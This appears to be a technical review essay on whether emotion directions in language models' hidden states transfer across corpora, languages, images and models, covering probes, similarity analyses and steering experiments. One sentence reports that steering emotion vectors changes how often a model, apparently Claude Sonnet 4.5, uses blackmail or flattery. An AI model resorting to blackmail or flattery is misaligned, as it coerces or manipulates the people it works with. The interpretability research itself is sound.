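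The first token may be responsible. Many models give it an unusually large hidden state. Qwen2.5 puts no start marker before a bare text, so the first word of each Reddit comment would have that large state, and it would count for more in the average when the comment is short. The sentiment experiments placed their texts inside a chat prompt, where some other token comes first. The raw valence direction may therefore mostly reflect a difference in length between positive and negative comments. The researchers did not test this explanation.

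Cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 after the correction are good evidence that Reddit emotions and sentiment labels share a pleasant-unpleasant direction. It's harder to judge how closely they agree, because the study gives no split-half cosines to set a ceiling. Emotion and sentiment are also different concepts, since a critic can praise a sad film.

The researchers also tested transfer to 20,000 Amazon reviews, using classifiers trained on film reviews or tweets and applied unchanged. When the input included both raw emotion scores and the model's own preference for the answer "positive" over "negative", accuracy was 92.7–95.9%. The preference alone gave 92.1–95.9%. Adding the emotion scores changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 percentage points, so the high accuracies are little evidence about the emotion vectors.

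To choose the layer, the researchers tested seven emotion vectors from GoEmotions, including those for anger and fear, on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations. They scored how well each vector separated its emotion from the other six combined, so a fear vector could score well by separating fear from joy, excitement and gratitude even if it did not separate fear from anger.

### Genres and periods

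In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) tested a readout on a wider range of texts, using three corpora with continuous human ratings of valence. EmoBank has 10,062 sentences from letters, blogs, newspapers, essays, fiction and travel guides. The second corpus has 2,895 Facebook posts. Fiction4 has 6,300 lines and sentences from Sylvia Plath's poetry, Ernest Hemingway's prose, H.C. Andersen's fairy tales and Danish hymns, the oldest from 1798.

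In each corpus, they averaged the sentences at least one standard deviation above the mean valence and subtracted the average of those at least one standard deviation below it. They projected sentences onto the difference and compared the scores with the human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation.

| Tested on | Vector from Fiction4 | Vector from EmoBank | Vector from Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
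| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| EmoBank | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Using a vector from another corpus lowered the correlation by at most 0.04. The vector from Fiction4 ranked EmoBank's sentences slightly better than it ranked Fiction4's. Fiction4 mixes English and Danish, so the table does not separately measure transfer from one language to the other.

The researchers base their claim of portability on these correlations, not on cosine similarities between the corpora's vectors. They also used a sentence-embedding model, which turns a sentence into one vector and does not generate text. It is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, so a shared sentiment direction may be easier to find in its vectors than in the hidden states of Llama or Gemma.

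Vectors for arousal and dominance matched the ratings less closely than those for valence, even within a single corpus. In EmoBank, the correlations on held-out sentences were 0.71 for valence, 0.36 for arousal and 0.35 for dominance. Inconsistent ratings may be the reason, because EmoBank's raters agreed even less about arousal and dominance than about valence. For the Facebook posts, where raters agreed closely about arousal, the correlation for arousal was 0.65.

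Only EmoBank has ratings for dominance, the scale that matters most for distinguishing anger from fear, so Lyngbaek and colleagues could not test a dominance vector on a second corpus.

### Whether neutral lies on the line

The banana in the paper's title comes from a test of whether sentiment is linear. If it were, the average neutral sentence would lie on the line between the negative and positive averages. The researchers found that it lies off that line, so the three averages form a triangle. When they plotted Fiction4, the sentences formed a curved band, which resembles the V shape that Choi and Weber found in emotion maps.

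They also report that the negative-to-positive vector is closer to each of the two shorter steps than the steps are to each other, and take this as a sign that it is the central axis. But this ordering follows from arithmetic, because the full vector is the sum of the two steps and a sum of two vectors always lies between them. The angle between the steps is more informative. For example, if negative is at (0, 0), neutral at (1, 1) and positive at (2, 0), the steps are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with the full vector.

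The bend matters when two corpora use different baselines. Joy minus neutral in one corpus and joy minus sadness in the other would point in different directions even if the model arranged all three emotions identically in both.

### English and Chinese

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, looked for shared features instead of a shared direction. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

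z = δ(Wh + b) and h ≈ Σ z_i f_i

Each f_i is a fixed direction, called a feature, and z_i is its activation in the hidden state h. The matrix W and the vector b come from training, and δ sets weak activations to zero, so most features are inactive for any given text. The dictionary has many more features than the hidden state has entries. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable thing, whereas a single entry of the hidden state usually responds to many.

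For each of 26 emotions, Wu and colleagues selected up to ten words that people associate with its name and collected every feature these words activated. They did this separately for English and Chinese in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They then trained boosted decision trees, a flexible regression method, to predict human valence and arousal ratings of words from the feature activations. Finally, they applied the trees trained on one language to the other.

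Features from both languages' emotion sets predicted the ratings about as well as the full dictionary, and better than features from neither set. Predictions were less accurate across languages than within one, and less accurate for arousal than for valence.

The selection of features was broad, however. In one dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma, the English set had 8,249 and the Chinese set 7,947. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 4,000 features. The selection was narrower in a larger dictionary for Llama, where the sets contained 10% and 13% of all features. Features in neither set also make a weak control, because no selected emotion word activates them and many may be inactive for ordinary words too. A better control would be features that are as active as the selected ones but unrelated to emotion.

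This was a test of a readout, and decision trees don't even define a single direction. Nor do shared features guarantee similar contrasts. In terms of features, the contrast is approximately

Σ (average z_i for anger − average z_i for fear) f_i

The English and Chinese contrasts can combine the same features f_i with different weights. For example, if two perpendicular features of equal length have weights of 3 and 1 in English but 1 and 3 in Chinese, the cosine between the contrasts is 0.6.

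### Two models as authors and readers

Researchers can use model-generated stories to vary the author of a corpus while keeping everything else nearly constant. van der Ben and colleagues had Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write 1,539 stories about the same 171 emotions, then ran both corpora through both models. For each corpus and layer, they correlated the first principal component of the emotion vectors with human valence ratings. The table gives selected layers, including the one with the highest correlation for each combination of model and corpus.

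| Reading model and layer | Apertus stories | Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, layer 20 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Apertus-8B, layer 23 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Apertus-8B, layer 31 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 12 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 13 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 16 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

At their best layers, both models arrange the emotions in both corpora largely by valence. At other layers, such as layer 12 of Gemma, the two corpora give completely different results. One layer later, the correlation for Apertus stories rises from 0.06 to 0.79. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so valence was probably present at layer 12 but was not the largest difference among the stories. This may also explain the collapse at layer 17, since the overall arrangement of the emotions changed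 little there.

The study did not compare the directions from the two corpora or test a readout from one corpus on the other. The cosines it reports are between valence axes at different layers of one model. Two axes can both order emotions by valence and still be perpendicular, so two high correlations do not show that the corpora share a direction.

Results for arousal depended much more on which model wrote the stories. The correlation between the second component and human arousal ratings never exceeded 0.21 on the stories by Apertus, but it reached 0.45 in Apertus-8B and 0.43 in Gemma-4-E4B on the stories by Gemma. Gemma's stories gave higher correlations in both models, so the difference can't be explained by an advantage for each model on its own writing. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues to arousal but did not check. Gemma's stories were also shorter,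 at about 144 words compared with 215 for Apertus.

### Emotions that a text does not name

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, applied the 171-emotion recipe at full scale to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To test the vectors on a different kind of text, Hong wrote 12 short scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a child's first steps for happiness and the death of a dog for sadness. Hong then ranked 12 emotion vectors by their similarity to the hidden state of each scenario's last token at layer 21.

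The intended emotion ranked first in 9 of the 12 scenarios, compared with one expected by chance. Its mean rank was 1.33, so in the other three it must have ranked second, second and third. The vectors came from averages over stories of 100–150 words, so the readout still worked after a change in length, form and token position. But 12 scenarios is a small sample, and the totals don't show which emotions ranked above the intended one.

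Hong also varied a number in six templates, such as the dose of a painkiller or the hours since a meal. The readings for four emotions moved in the expected direction in 19 of 24 cases, compared with 12 expected by chance.

An error in the report makes its numbers less trustworthy. It plots "cosine similarities" from −1.5 to 2.0, although a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. It attributes this range to the length of Llama's hidden states, but a cosine does not depend on length. If the values are projections onto vectors of length 1, the rankings within each scenario still hold.

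Hong also mentions one direct comparison, in which emotion vectors from an earlier set of 1,500 stories had a cosine of 0.95 with those from the full set of 205,200. That is high, given that the earlier set had only 50 stories per emotion, but the two sets were made in much the same way, and Llama appears to have written both.

The figure is also for individual emotion vectors, and the contrasts between them can match less closely. Suppose the anger and fear vectors have length 1, each has a cosine of 0.95 with its counterpart, and their errors are independent. The expected cosine between the two contrasts is then 0.89 if anger and fear have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, and 0.69 if they have a cosine of 0.9.

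### What one author leaves in a contrast

An author's general style cancels in a contrast because it is part of the corpus offset, but habits tied to one emotion remain. If a model gives nearly every angry character a clenched jaw and puts nearly every frightened one in a dark corridor, the anger-minus-fear direction will partly reflect jaws and corridors.

The contrast vector from a corpus can be written as g + q, where g is the part that any author would produce and q comes from the author's habits. Suppose g has length 3, q has length 2, and the two are perpendicular. The vectors from two large corpora by the same author share both parts and have a cosine of 1. If the corpora are by two authors with unrelated habits, the vectors share only g and their cosine is 9/13 = 0.69. A split-half cosine cannot detect this drop, because both halves of a corpus have the same author.

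The agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2 27B may partly reflect shared authorship, because Claude wrote the stories in both Sofroniew and colleagues' study and Hollowell's replication. Van der Ben and colleagues recovered valence from stories by two other authors, which suggests that authorship matters little for valence. It may matter more for arousal, where Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 at the main layer, compared with at most 0.21 for the stories by Apertus. The models and the number of stories also differed, so authorship is only one possible reason for the gap.

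Different models may also share writing habits. All these studies used nearly the same prompt, which emphasises behaviour and bodily sensations instead of emotion words. Stories by any model that follows it may describe sensations such as a racing heart more often than human writing does. Language models also learn from overlapping text, possibly including one another's output.

None of these studies measured how much of the agreement between corpora comes from the same model having written them. A direct test would have one model write two corpora, on different topics and from different prompts, and compare their contrast cosine with that of corpora written by different models. Adding a human-written corpus would show whether generated stories agree more with each other than with human text.

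### Broad and fine contrasts

The contrast between pleasant and unpleasant has transferred in every study that tested it, though sometimes with considerable loss. Results for arousal were weaker and depended more on the corpus, and no study in this group tested dominance across corpora. Anger minus fear therefore probably transfers less well than joy minus sadness.

Any of three problems could weaken the transfer of finer distinctions between corpora, even if the model used identical directions in each. A shorter contrast vector is noisier for the same number of texts. Human raters in EmoBank agree less about arousal and dominance than about valence. Annotators may also apply "positive" and "negative" more consistently across genres than "anger" and "fear".

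None of the studies reports a cosine between anger-minus-fear contrasts from two corpora, or how accurately one corpus's contrast separates angry from fearful texts in another. Both could be computed from the stories by Apertus and Gemma, but with only nine stories per emotion, sampling error would keep the results low even if the true contrasts were identical. Hong's cosine of 0.95 allows a rough estimate. If the difference between Hong's two story sets came only from sampling error, and the other models' stories vary as much as Llama's, two estimates of the same emotion vector from nine stories each would have a cosine of about 0.64. The cosine for a contrast between two similar emotions would be even lower.

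## When directions differ but relations among emotions agree

Emotion vectors from two corpora can have the same arrangement even when their anger-minus-fear contrasts have a low cosine. In both, anger may be near disgust and far from joy, while the orientation of the whole arrangement in the space of hidden states differs. Researchers can detect this agreement by comparing the relations among emotions within each corpus, or by rotating one corpus's vectors to fit the other's.

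### A quarter turn

Suppose hidden states had two entries, and two corpora, P and Q, gave these emotion vectors:

| Emotion | Corpus P | Corpus Q |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) |
| Fear | (−1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| Joy | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

Rotating P's vectors by 90 degrees, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x), produces Q's vectors. Anger minus fear is (0, 4) in P and (−4, 0) in Q, so the cosine between the two contrasts is 0. The cosine is also 0 between each other contrast or emotion vector in P and its counterpart in Q. But the distances and cosines among the emotions are the same in both corpora. Anger and fear are 4 apart and have a cosine of −0.6, and joy is about 3.6 from each.

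### Comparing tables of similarities

To compare relations, a researcher can compute the cosine between each pair of emotion vectors within each corpus, then correlate the two lists of cosines, as Jeong did for different extraction settings. With six emotions, each list has 15 cosines. Neuroscientists introduced this method in 2008 as representational similarity analysis. The usual version, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes, correlates ranks, so it tests whether the pairs have the same order of similarity in both corpora.

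A rotation R has no effect on the result, because it leaves every dot product unchanged:

(Ra) · (Rb) = a · b

Rotation also preserves the distances used to compute the stress and distortion measures that Reichman and colleagues reported. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) treats insensitivity to rotation as a reasonable requirement for comparing representations. The requirement makes sense for two different networks, which have no common coordinates, but a method that meets it ignores the coordinates that two corpora share in the same layer of one model.

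A high correlation can also hide a difference between corpora in how similar anger and fear are. If anger and fear are the most similar of the 15 pairs in one corpus and the least similar in the other, while the remaining 14 pairs keep their order, the rank correlation is still 0.63.

Sampling error limits how closely two models' tables of similarities between emotions can be expected to agree. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) measures that limit for six versions of Gemma 2, with base and instruction-tuned models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model processed the same stories for 171 emotions. The cosine between two models' tables ranged from 0.992 to 0.996. When Hollowell resampled the stories for a single model, 95% of the pairs of resampled tables had a cosine of 0.9976 or higher. The models therefore share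 almost the same relations among emotions, with small differences that sampling error doesn't explain.

### Fitting a rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation itself. A researcher stacks one corpus's emotion vectors as the rows of a matrix X and the other's as the rows of Y, in the same order, then finds the matrix R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition lets R rotate or mirror the space but not stretch it. *Geometric Stability* (2026) gives the solution, which uses a singular value decomposition. This splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Leaving out the stretch gives the best R:

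XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, so R = UVᵀ

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three requirements for the method: matched pairs, the same number of dimensions on both sides, and a linear relation. Emotion directions extracted from two corpora meet the first two requirements if the corpora have the same labels and the directions come from the same layer of one model.

A good fit is easy to get. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable angles, whereas six emotion vectors with their average removed span at most five dimensions. Some rotation can always lay those five dimensions onto the other corpus's five, so only a difference in shape can spoil the fit. The test therefore has to use an emotion that played no part in the fitting:

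1. Leave out one emotion, such as fear, and fit R on the others.
2. Apply R to the fear vector from the first corpus and take its cosine with the fear vector from the second.
3. Repeat this for every emotion and average the cosines.
4. Shuffle the emotion labels in one corpus, repeat the first three steps many times, and compare the real average with the shuffled ones.

With few emotions, this test can fail even when the shapes match. Suppose the map from P to Q is fitted on anger and fear alone, after subtracting their average in each corpus. These two emotions determine only that the map takes (0, 4) to (−4, 0). A quarter turn does this and sends joy to (0, 2), its true position in Q. A reflection that changes (x, y) into (−y, −x) fits anger and fear equally well but sends joy to (0, −2). The fit can be used to predict only the part of a left-out emotion that lies along the differences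 among the fitted emotions.

This limit matters less with many emotions. Hollowell fitted each map on about 137 of the 171 emotions and predicted the rest. For maps between the smallest and the largest base model, the median held-out cosine was 0.972, and every predicted vector was closer to its own emotion than to any of the other 170. None of 10,000 label shuffles did as well. Near-synonyms make the task easier, because when "scared" is held out, "afraid" is usually among the fitted emotions.

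The shared shape may come largely from the stories' vocabulary. Hollowell also tested vectors from two sets of stories on different topics. Comparing word counts, without a language model or a rotation, matched about 88% of the emotions across the two sets, which was as accurate as the fitted maps. Maps between the models' fixed token vectors also placed every held-out emotion nearest its own counterpart. The relations among emotions can therefore agree before a model's first layer has processed the text.

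### Stories, faces and scenes

Bohao Xing and colleagues applied both tests to several sources within the same model in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They used three models that accept text and images: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. The emotions were anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The seven sources were:

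- three sets of stories, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL, with 1,200 stories per emotion in each
- AffectNet, a collection of photographs of faces, with 3,000 per emotion
- RAF-DB, another collection of photographs of faces, with 281 to 500 per emotion
- synthetic portraits, with 3,000 per emotion
- synthetic scenes meant to evoke an emotion, also with 3,000 per emotion

The researchers took hidden states at layer 24 and averaged them over the later tokens of each story or all the tokens of each image. They centred and cleaned the vectors for each source as Sofroniew and colleagues had done, then scaled them to length 1. They compared every set of stories with every set of images in each model, which gave 36 comparisons.

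The table shows the range over nine comparisons for each image source, each averaged over the six emotions. The last column shows how many standard deviations the held-out cosine is from the mean of 500 label shuffles. Xing and colleagues set their threshold at 2 standard deviations.

| Image source | Cosine before rotation | Held-out cosine | Distance from shuffled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 0.16–0.27 | 0.29–0.43 | 3.5–4.3 |
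| Synthetic portraits | 0.22–0.31 | 0.33–0.53 | 3.8–4.6 |
| Synthetic scenes | 0.19–0.28 | 0.29–0.36 | 2.6–4.3 |
| RAF-DB | 0.15–0.26 | 0.08–0.21 | 0.8–2.8 |

All 27 comparisons with the first three image sources passed the threshold, but only four of the nine with RAF-DB did. In eight of those nine, the rotation made the match worse.

Fitting and testing on the same six emotions gave cosines of 0.89 to 0.98, but replacing the image vectors with random directions still gave 0.86. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the six emotion vectors are also fairly evenly spread, so the two sets have similar shapes. When the tested emotions were held out of the fit, random directions gave a cosine of 0.00.

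The 27 positive results are weaker evidence than 27 independent ones would be, because InternVL3.5 is built on a Qwen3 language model and the comparisons share sources. The results also don't isolate relations among emotions. Five emotions leave most of the rotation undetermined, so Xing and colleagues chose the solution that changes the space least. Some of the similarity present before rotation therefore carries over to the held-out emotion, and shuffling the labels removes this similarity along with the relations among emotions. The gain over the original cosine, between 0.05 and 0.26 in these 27 comparisons, is a more cautious measure of what the rotation adds.

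Comparisons between models avoid this problem. Emotion vectors from Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL have cosines near 0 before rotation, yet their held-out cosines ranged from 0.13 to 0.45, and all seven sources passed the threshold. These values are low partly because five emotions say little about a sixth. If the two shapes were identical but had unrelated directions, the expected held-out cosine would be roughly

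1 − 25 / Σ(1/s_i)

where the s_i are the shares of variance on the five principal components of the emotion vectors. Six equally spaced emotions have shares of 0.2 each, which gives 0. With Qwen3-VL's shares, the formula gives 0.13, 0.39 and 0.38 for the three sets of stories, and the measured values were 0.13, 0.34 and 0.38. The shapes in the two models must therefore be nearly the same. The largest shortfall was for synthetic portraits, at 0.45 compared with about 0.62.

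Emotion vectors from stories by different authors agreed in direction as well as shape. Their cosines were 0.60 to 0.71 without rotation, and the held-out cosines after rotation were 0.59 to 0.73, so rotation added almost nothing. With 1,200 stories per emotion, sampling error probably explains little of why the cosines were below 1. The researchers removed different neutral components from each source, which may have lowered the cosines. These figures are for individual emotion vectors, and the study doesn't report cosines for anger minus fear.

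### How the source changes the relations

The relations among emotions varied more between sources than between models. The median rank correlation between similarity tables was 0.95 for the same source in two models and 0.66 for two sources in the same model.

Xing and colleagues also report linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), the cosine between two tables of dot products after subtracting each source's average vector. The medians were 0.99 between models and 0.90 between sources. CKA starts from a high baseline when there are only six emotions. If PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios of the two sets of vectors, its average over all possible label shuffles is

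√(PR₁ × PR₂) / 5

For AffectNet and the Qwen3-Max stories in Qwen3-VL, this gives about 0.76. The real value was 0.93, which is better than chance but not as close to perfect as it appears.

RAF-DB was the main exception to the shared relations. Its median rank correlation with the other sources was 0.04, compared with 0.75 among the other six. Small samples probably don't explain this, because the RAF-DB tables from different models correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. But the models were all given the same photographs, so their agreement could reflect peculiarities of that sample.

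The disgust vector was near anger and the fear vector near surprise when extracted from AffectNet, but with RAF-DB, disgust was near happiness and fear near anger. When the researchers used Qwen3-VL's disgust vector from RAF-DB to search the test photographs, only 8% of the top 50 were labeled "disgust", while 46% showed happy faces and 44% neutral ones. Changing the photographs can therefore change how a model's anger and fear vectors relate, even when the emotion labels stay the same.

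### Steering images with text vectors

Xing and colleagues then tested whether emotion vectors from stories affect how a model interprets a face. They showed each model photographs that it had classified correctly and asked how the person felt. At every image token, they added an emotion vector half as long as the average hidden state. The text vectors came from Qwen3-VL's stories, and the researchers did not rotate them.

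The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the injected emotion.

| Model | AffectNet, text vector | AffectNet, image vector | RAF-DB, text vector | RAF-DB, image vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | +4.77 | +4.96 | +6.07 | +5.34 |
| InternVL3.5 | +1.88 | +2.19 | +2.40 | +1.88 |
| Ministral-3 | +1.20 | +1.29 | +1.33 | +1.25 |

The other five emotions became less probable on average in every case, and subtracting the vectors reversed both effects. Random directions changed the log-probabilities in Qwen3-VL by at most 0.31.

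A higher log-probability did not always change the model's answer. Qwen3-VL's own image vector for disgust produced the answer "disgusted" for fewer than 1% of the AffectNet photographs tested, while the other five vectors produced the matching answer for 14–60%. The researchers averaged the effects on the other five emotions, so the results don't show whether adding the anger vector makes fear in particular less likely.

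The text and image vectors for Qwen3-VL on AffectNet have an average cosine of only 0.25, but their effects are almost equal. A simple account is that both contain the same effective part, c, along with remainders, r₁ and r₂, that do little:

text vector = 0.5c + 0.87r₁

image vector = 0.5c + 0.87r₂

If c, r₁ and r₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine is 0.25, even though both vectors add the same amount of c. The low cosine would then come from r₁ and r₂, which have no effect, and the model would be using a shared direction rather than a rotated copy.

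Another experiment supports this account. The researchers aligned the three models, then averaged emotion vectors over all the models and seven sources to find a shared subspace of at most five dimensions. They split Qwen3-VL's image vectors into the part inside this subspace and the part outside it. When the two parts were scaled to equal length, the inside part raised the injected emotion's log-probability by 5.39 and the outside part raised it by 1.00. They did not split the text vectors this way, so text and image vectors may still work partly through different directions.

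### What a shared shape means in one layer

In the example with corpora P and Q, suppose a later layer uses the second entry of the hidden state to tell anger from fear. In P, that entry is 2 for anger, −2 for fear and 0 for joy. In Q, it is −1 for both anger and fear, and 2 for joy. The layer can therefore tell anger from fear in P, but in Q it only separates joy from the other two, even though the relations among the emotions are identical in both corpora.

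*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) states the general rule that rotating a network's hidden states leaves its output unchanged only if the later layers change to compensate. Two separately trained models can have later layers suited to their different coordinates, but within one model, texts from P and Q pass through the same later layers.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) points out that the changes similarity measures typically ignore, such as rotation and uniform rescaling, are nearly the same as those that leave decoding accuracy unchanged. If the relations among emotions agree across two corpora, this suggests that a researcher could train a similarly accurate probe on each. It does not imply that a probe trained on one would work on the other, or that any later layer treats anger the same way in both.

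Agreement in relations is weaker evidence for a common representation than agreement in direction. Two sets of vectors that match in direction and length always have the same relations, but sets with the same relations can point in different directions. Reichman and colleagues' probes worked without rotation when moved from synthetic to human-written text, which is evidence of shared directions.

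A defender of a common representation can reply that later layers may read both directions. Adding the readers for P and Q gives (−1, 1), which separates anger from fear by 4 in both corpora. But this combined reader ranks the three emotions differently in each corpus, scoring joy below fear in P and above anger in Q. If the two contrasts pointed in exactly opposite directions, no single linear reader could score anger above fear in both corpora, though a later layer could still use separate readers and combine their results.

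*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) offers some support for the idea that two different representations of an emotion could serve the same purpose. Its experiments often found high functional similarity between representations with low overall similarity, because a task requires only the relevant information to match. These results do not show that a particular model uses its emotion representations this way.

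A researcher could test whether the model's later layers need different anger-minus-fear directions for corpora P and Q. The test would steer texts from Q with P's contrast, once unrotated and once after a rotation fitted without anger or fear. If only the rotated contrast worked, the later layers would need a different direction for each corpus. If both worked equally well despite a cosine near 0 between them, the model could use either direction.

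## Whether the model uses the direction

Angry and fearful texts can differ along the same direction in two corpora even if the model never uses that direction. The texts contain different words, and hidden states carry information about those words from the first layer on, whether or not later layers use it. A high cosine between the contrasts from two corpora is therefore correlational evidence about how hidden states vary with the emotion labels. Some other feature that varies with the labels may affect the output instead.

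Steering tests whether the model uses a direction by experiment rather than by correlation. The researcher changes the hidden states along that direction, keeps the prompt the same, and checks whether the output changes.

### The steering test

To test an anger-minus-fear contrast c, a researcher changes the hidden states at one layer while the model writes:

h′ = h + αr c/‖c‖

Here r is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, so α = 0.1 adds a vector one-tenth as long as a typical one. People who don't know which texts come from the steered model then rate the anger and fear in each text. A quicker measure is to ask the model how a character feels and compare the probabilities it assigns to "angry" and "afraid".

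The fairest test is to add c to fearful prompts and subtract it from angry ones. Adding c to the mean activation for fearful text gives the mean for angry text, because μ_fear + (μ_anger − μ_fear) = μ_anger. Adding c to neutral text doesn't, because the contrast lacks the unpleasantness and agitation that anger and fear share. If c consists mostly of dominance, as in the human ratings, the result would be closer to calm confidence than to anger.

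Adding any large enough vector will change the model's output, so the test needs controls. Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much of the change would come from any disturbance of that size. Other contrasts, such as anger minus sadness or joy minus fear, show whether the effect is specific to anger and fear. Coherence ratings show whether the model still writes normally.

For small α, the change in the measured output is approximately

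αr ‖g‖ cos(g, c)

where g is the gradient, a vector that gives the change in the output for a small increase in each entry of the hidden state. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±0.016 with g. A contrast with a cosine of only 0.16 would therefore have about ten times the effect of a typical random vector.

A successful test shows that later layers can respond to the direction, but the model may rely on other information when it reads ordinary text. To check this, a researcher can remove the variation along the direction:

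h′ = h − (h · u − m) u

where u is c scaled to length 1 and m is the average reading along u. If the model then confuses anger with fear, it was using the direction. Tigges and colleagues ran a related experiment when they replaced one film review's sentiment reading with another's.

### From one corpus to another

In the cross-corpus version, the researcher takes the contrast from corpus A and uses it on prompts like the texts in corpus B. For example, a contrast from Reddit comments could steer the model as it continues news stories. The natural comparison is B's own contrast, added at the same layer and strength:

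recovery = effect of A's contrast on B / effect of B's contrast on B

A recovery of 0.9 would mean that the Reddit contrast works almost as well on news stories as the news contrast does. The ratio is informative only if the news contrast has a clear effect and random vectors of the same length don't. If any vector of that length made the text angrier, even an unrelated one could have a recovery near 1.

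### Vectors from stories and instructions

Sofroniew and colleagues extracted emotion vectors from stories and used them on a different kind of text, questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 about its preferences. They asked the model to choose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, which ranged from earning someone's trust to defrauding elderly people. They summarised the choices as Elo scores, the ratings used in chess.

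They then added an emotion vector to the tokens that named half of the activities, at several middle layers. The vector was half as long as an average hidden state. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that the model picks one of these activities over another that was equally rated before the change would rise from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and fall to about 15% with "hostile".

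The pattern across 35 emotion vectors is stronger evidence than either example. Before steering, the researchers measured how closely each vector's readings on the activities correlated with the model's preferences. These measurements predicted the size and sign of the steering effects, with a correlation of 0.85. A general disturbance can't explain this result, because the researchers applied all 35 vectors at the same strength, and some raised the scores while others lowered them.

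However, preferences depend heavily on whether an activity seems pleasant, so anger and fear could both lower the scores even if the model doesn't distinguish between them. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that steering produces text that fits the chosen emotion and changes how often the model uses blackmail or flattery.

Wang and colleagues ran a more specific test, in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to express one of six emotions. They removed the instruction to express an emotion and added the emotion's vector v to the last token of the input, at each of layers 11 to 20:

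h′ = h + 8 RMS(h) v

RMS(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h. The model's hidden states have 3,072 entries and v has length 1, so each added vector is about 14% as long as the hidden state. GPT-4o-mini classified 91.22% of the replies as expressing the intended emotion, compared with 98.96% when the researchers asked for the emotion in the prompt.

If the judge gave each reply a single emotion, this result implies that the model distinguished anger from fear in most cases. Vectors that controlled only whether a reply was pleasant would leave the choice among anger, fear, sadness and disgust to chance, so the success rate would be at most about 50%.

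Wang and colleagues generated their test set, which they call out-of-domain, with the same procedure as the texts used to extract the vectors, so this was not a cross-corpus test. The vectors also come from prompts that told the model which emotion to express, so adding one may partly restore that instruction when the prompt omits it. A vector extracted from angry Reddit comments, which the model only reads, might work less well.

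### Joy and anger in a larger model

Choi and Weber steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct between joy and anger with the prompt "Write one sentence." They added the weights of logistic probes, instead of differences between centroids, at three layers. In half the conditions they steered directly from one emotion to the other. In the rest they combined a step to neutral with a step from neutral to the target, hoping to keep the hidden states closer to the V shape they had found in the emotion maps.

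Three people rated 20 sentences per condition from 1 to 10, without knowing which condition each came from.

| Steering | Valence | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards joy, directly | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Towards joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Towards anger, directly | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Towards anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

Steering had a very large effect on valence, but steering towards anger also made most of the text incoherent. About 40% of the recognisable words in that text were expletives, so the low valence ratings may reflect swearing more than anger about anything in particular.

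The raters saw no sentences from the unsteered model or from a model steered with random vectors. The two direct conditions partly compensate for this gap because they used the same direction with opposite signs. A disturbance of that size didn't always ruin the text, so the loss of coherence must depend on which way the model is steered. Choi and Weber suggest that the anger vector pushes hidden states into regions the model never normally reaches, or that safety training has weakened the model's representation of negative emotions.

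Moving from anger to joy through neutral did not restore coherence. With unscaled differences of means at a single layer, adding the neutral step could not have changed the result, since (neutral − anger) + (joy − neutral) = joy − anger. The experiment also can't show whether the model uses the difference between anger and fear, because joy and anger differ mostly in valence.

### A trained steering module

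Reichman and colleagues achieved high success rates in steering on all their human-written corpora, but they trained a small network to do it. At selected layers, the network uses the hidden state's position along 40 principal components of the synthetic corpus to compute a shift, which it adds to the hidden state. They trained the network separately for each target emotion, to make the model name that emotion when asked about a text while keeping the final hidden state close to the original.

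Steering made Llama 3.1 8B assign the target emotion to 83% of English texts, up from 9% without steering, averaged over nine emotions. The share rose from 21% to 58% for anger and from 7% to 68% for fear. The average for the other languages rose from 8% to 84%.

These results don't show that a plain contrast vector would work on every corpus, because the network contains a nonlinear function (GELU) that lets it compute a different shift for each text. In three test cases, Reichman and colleagues removed GELU and retrained the module.

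| Emotion and corpus | Before steering | Full module | Without GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, French children's texts | 0.4% | 99.7% | 25.9% |
| Anger, English tweets | 7.0% | 42.7% | 11.0% |
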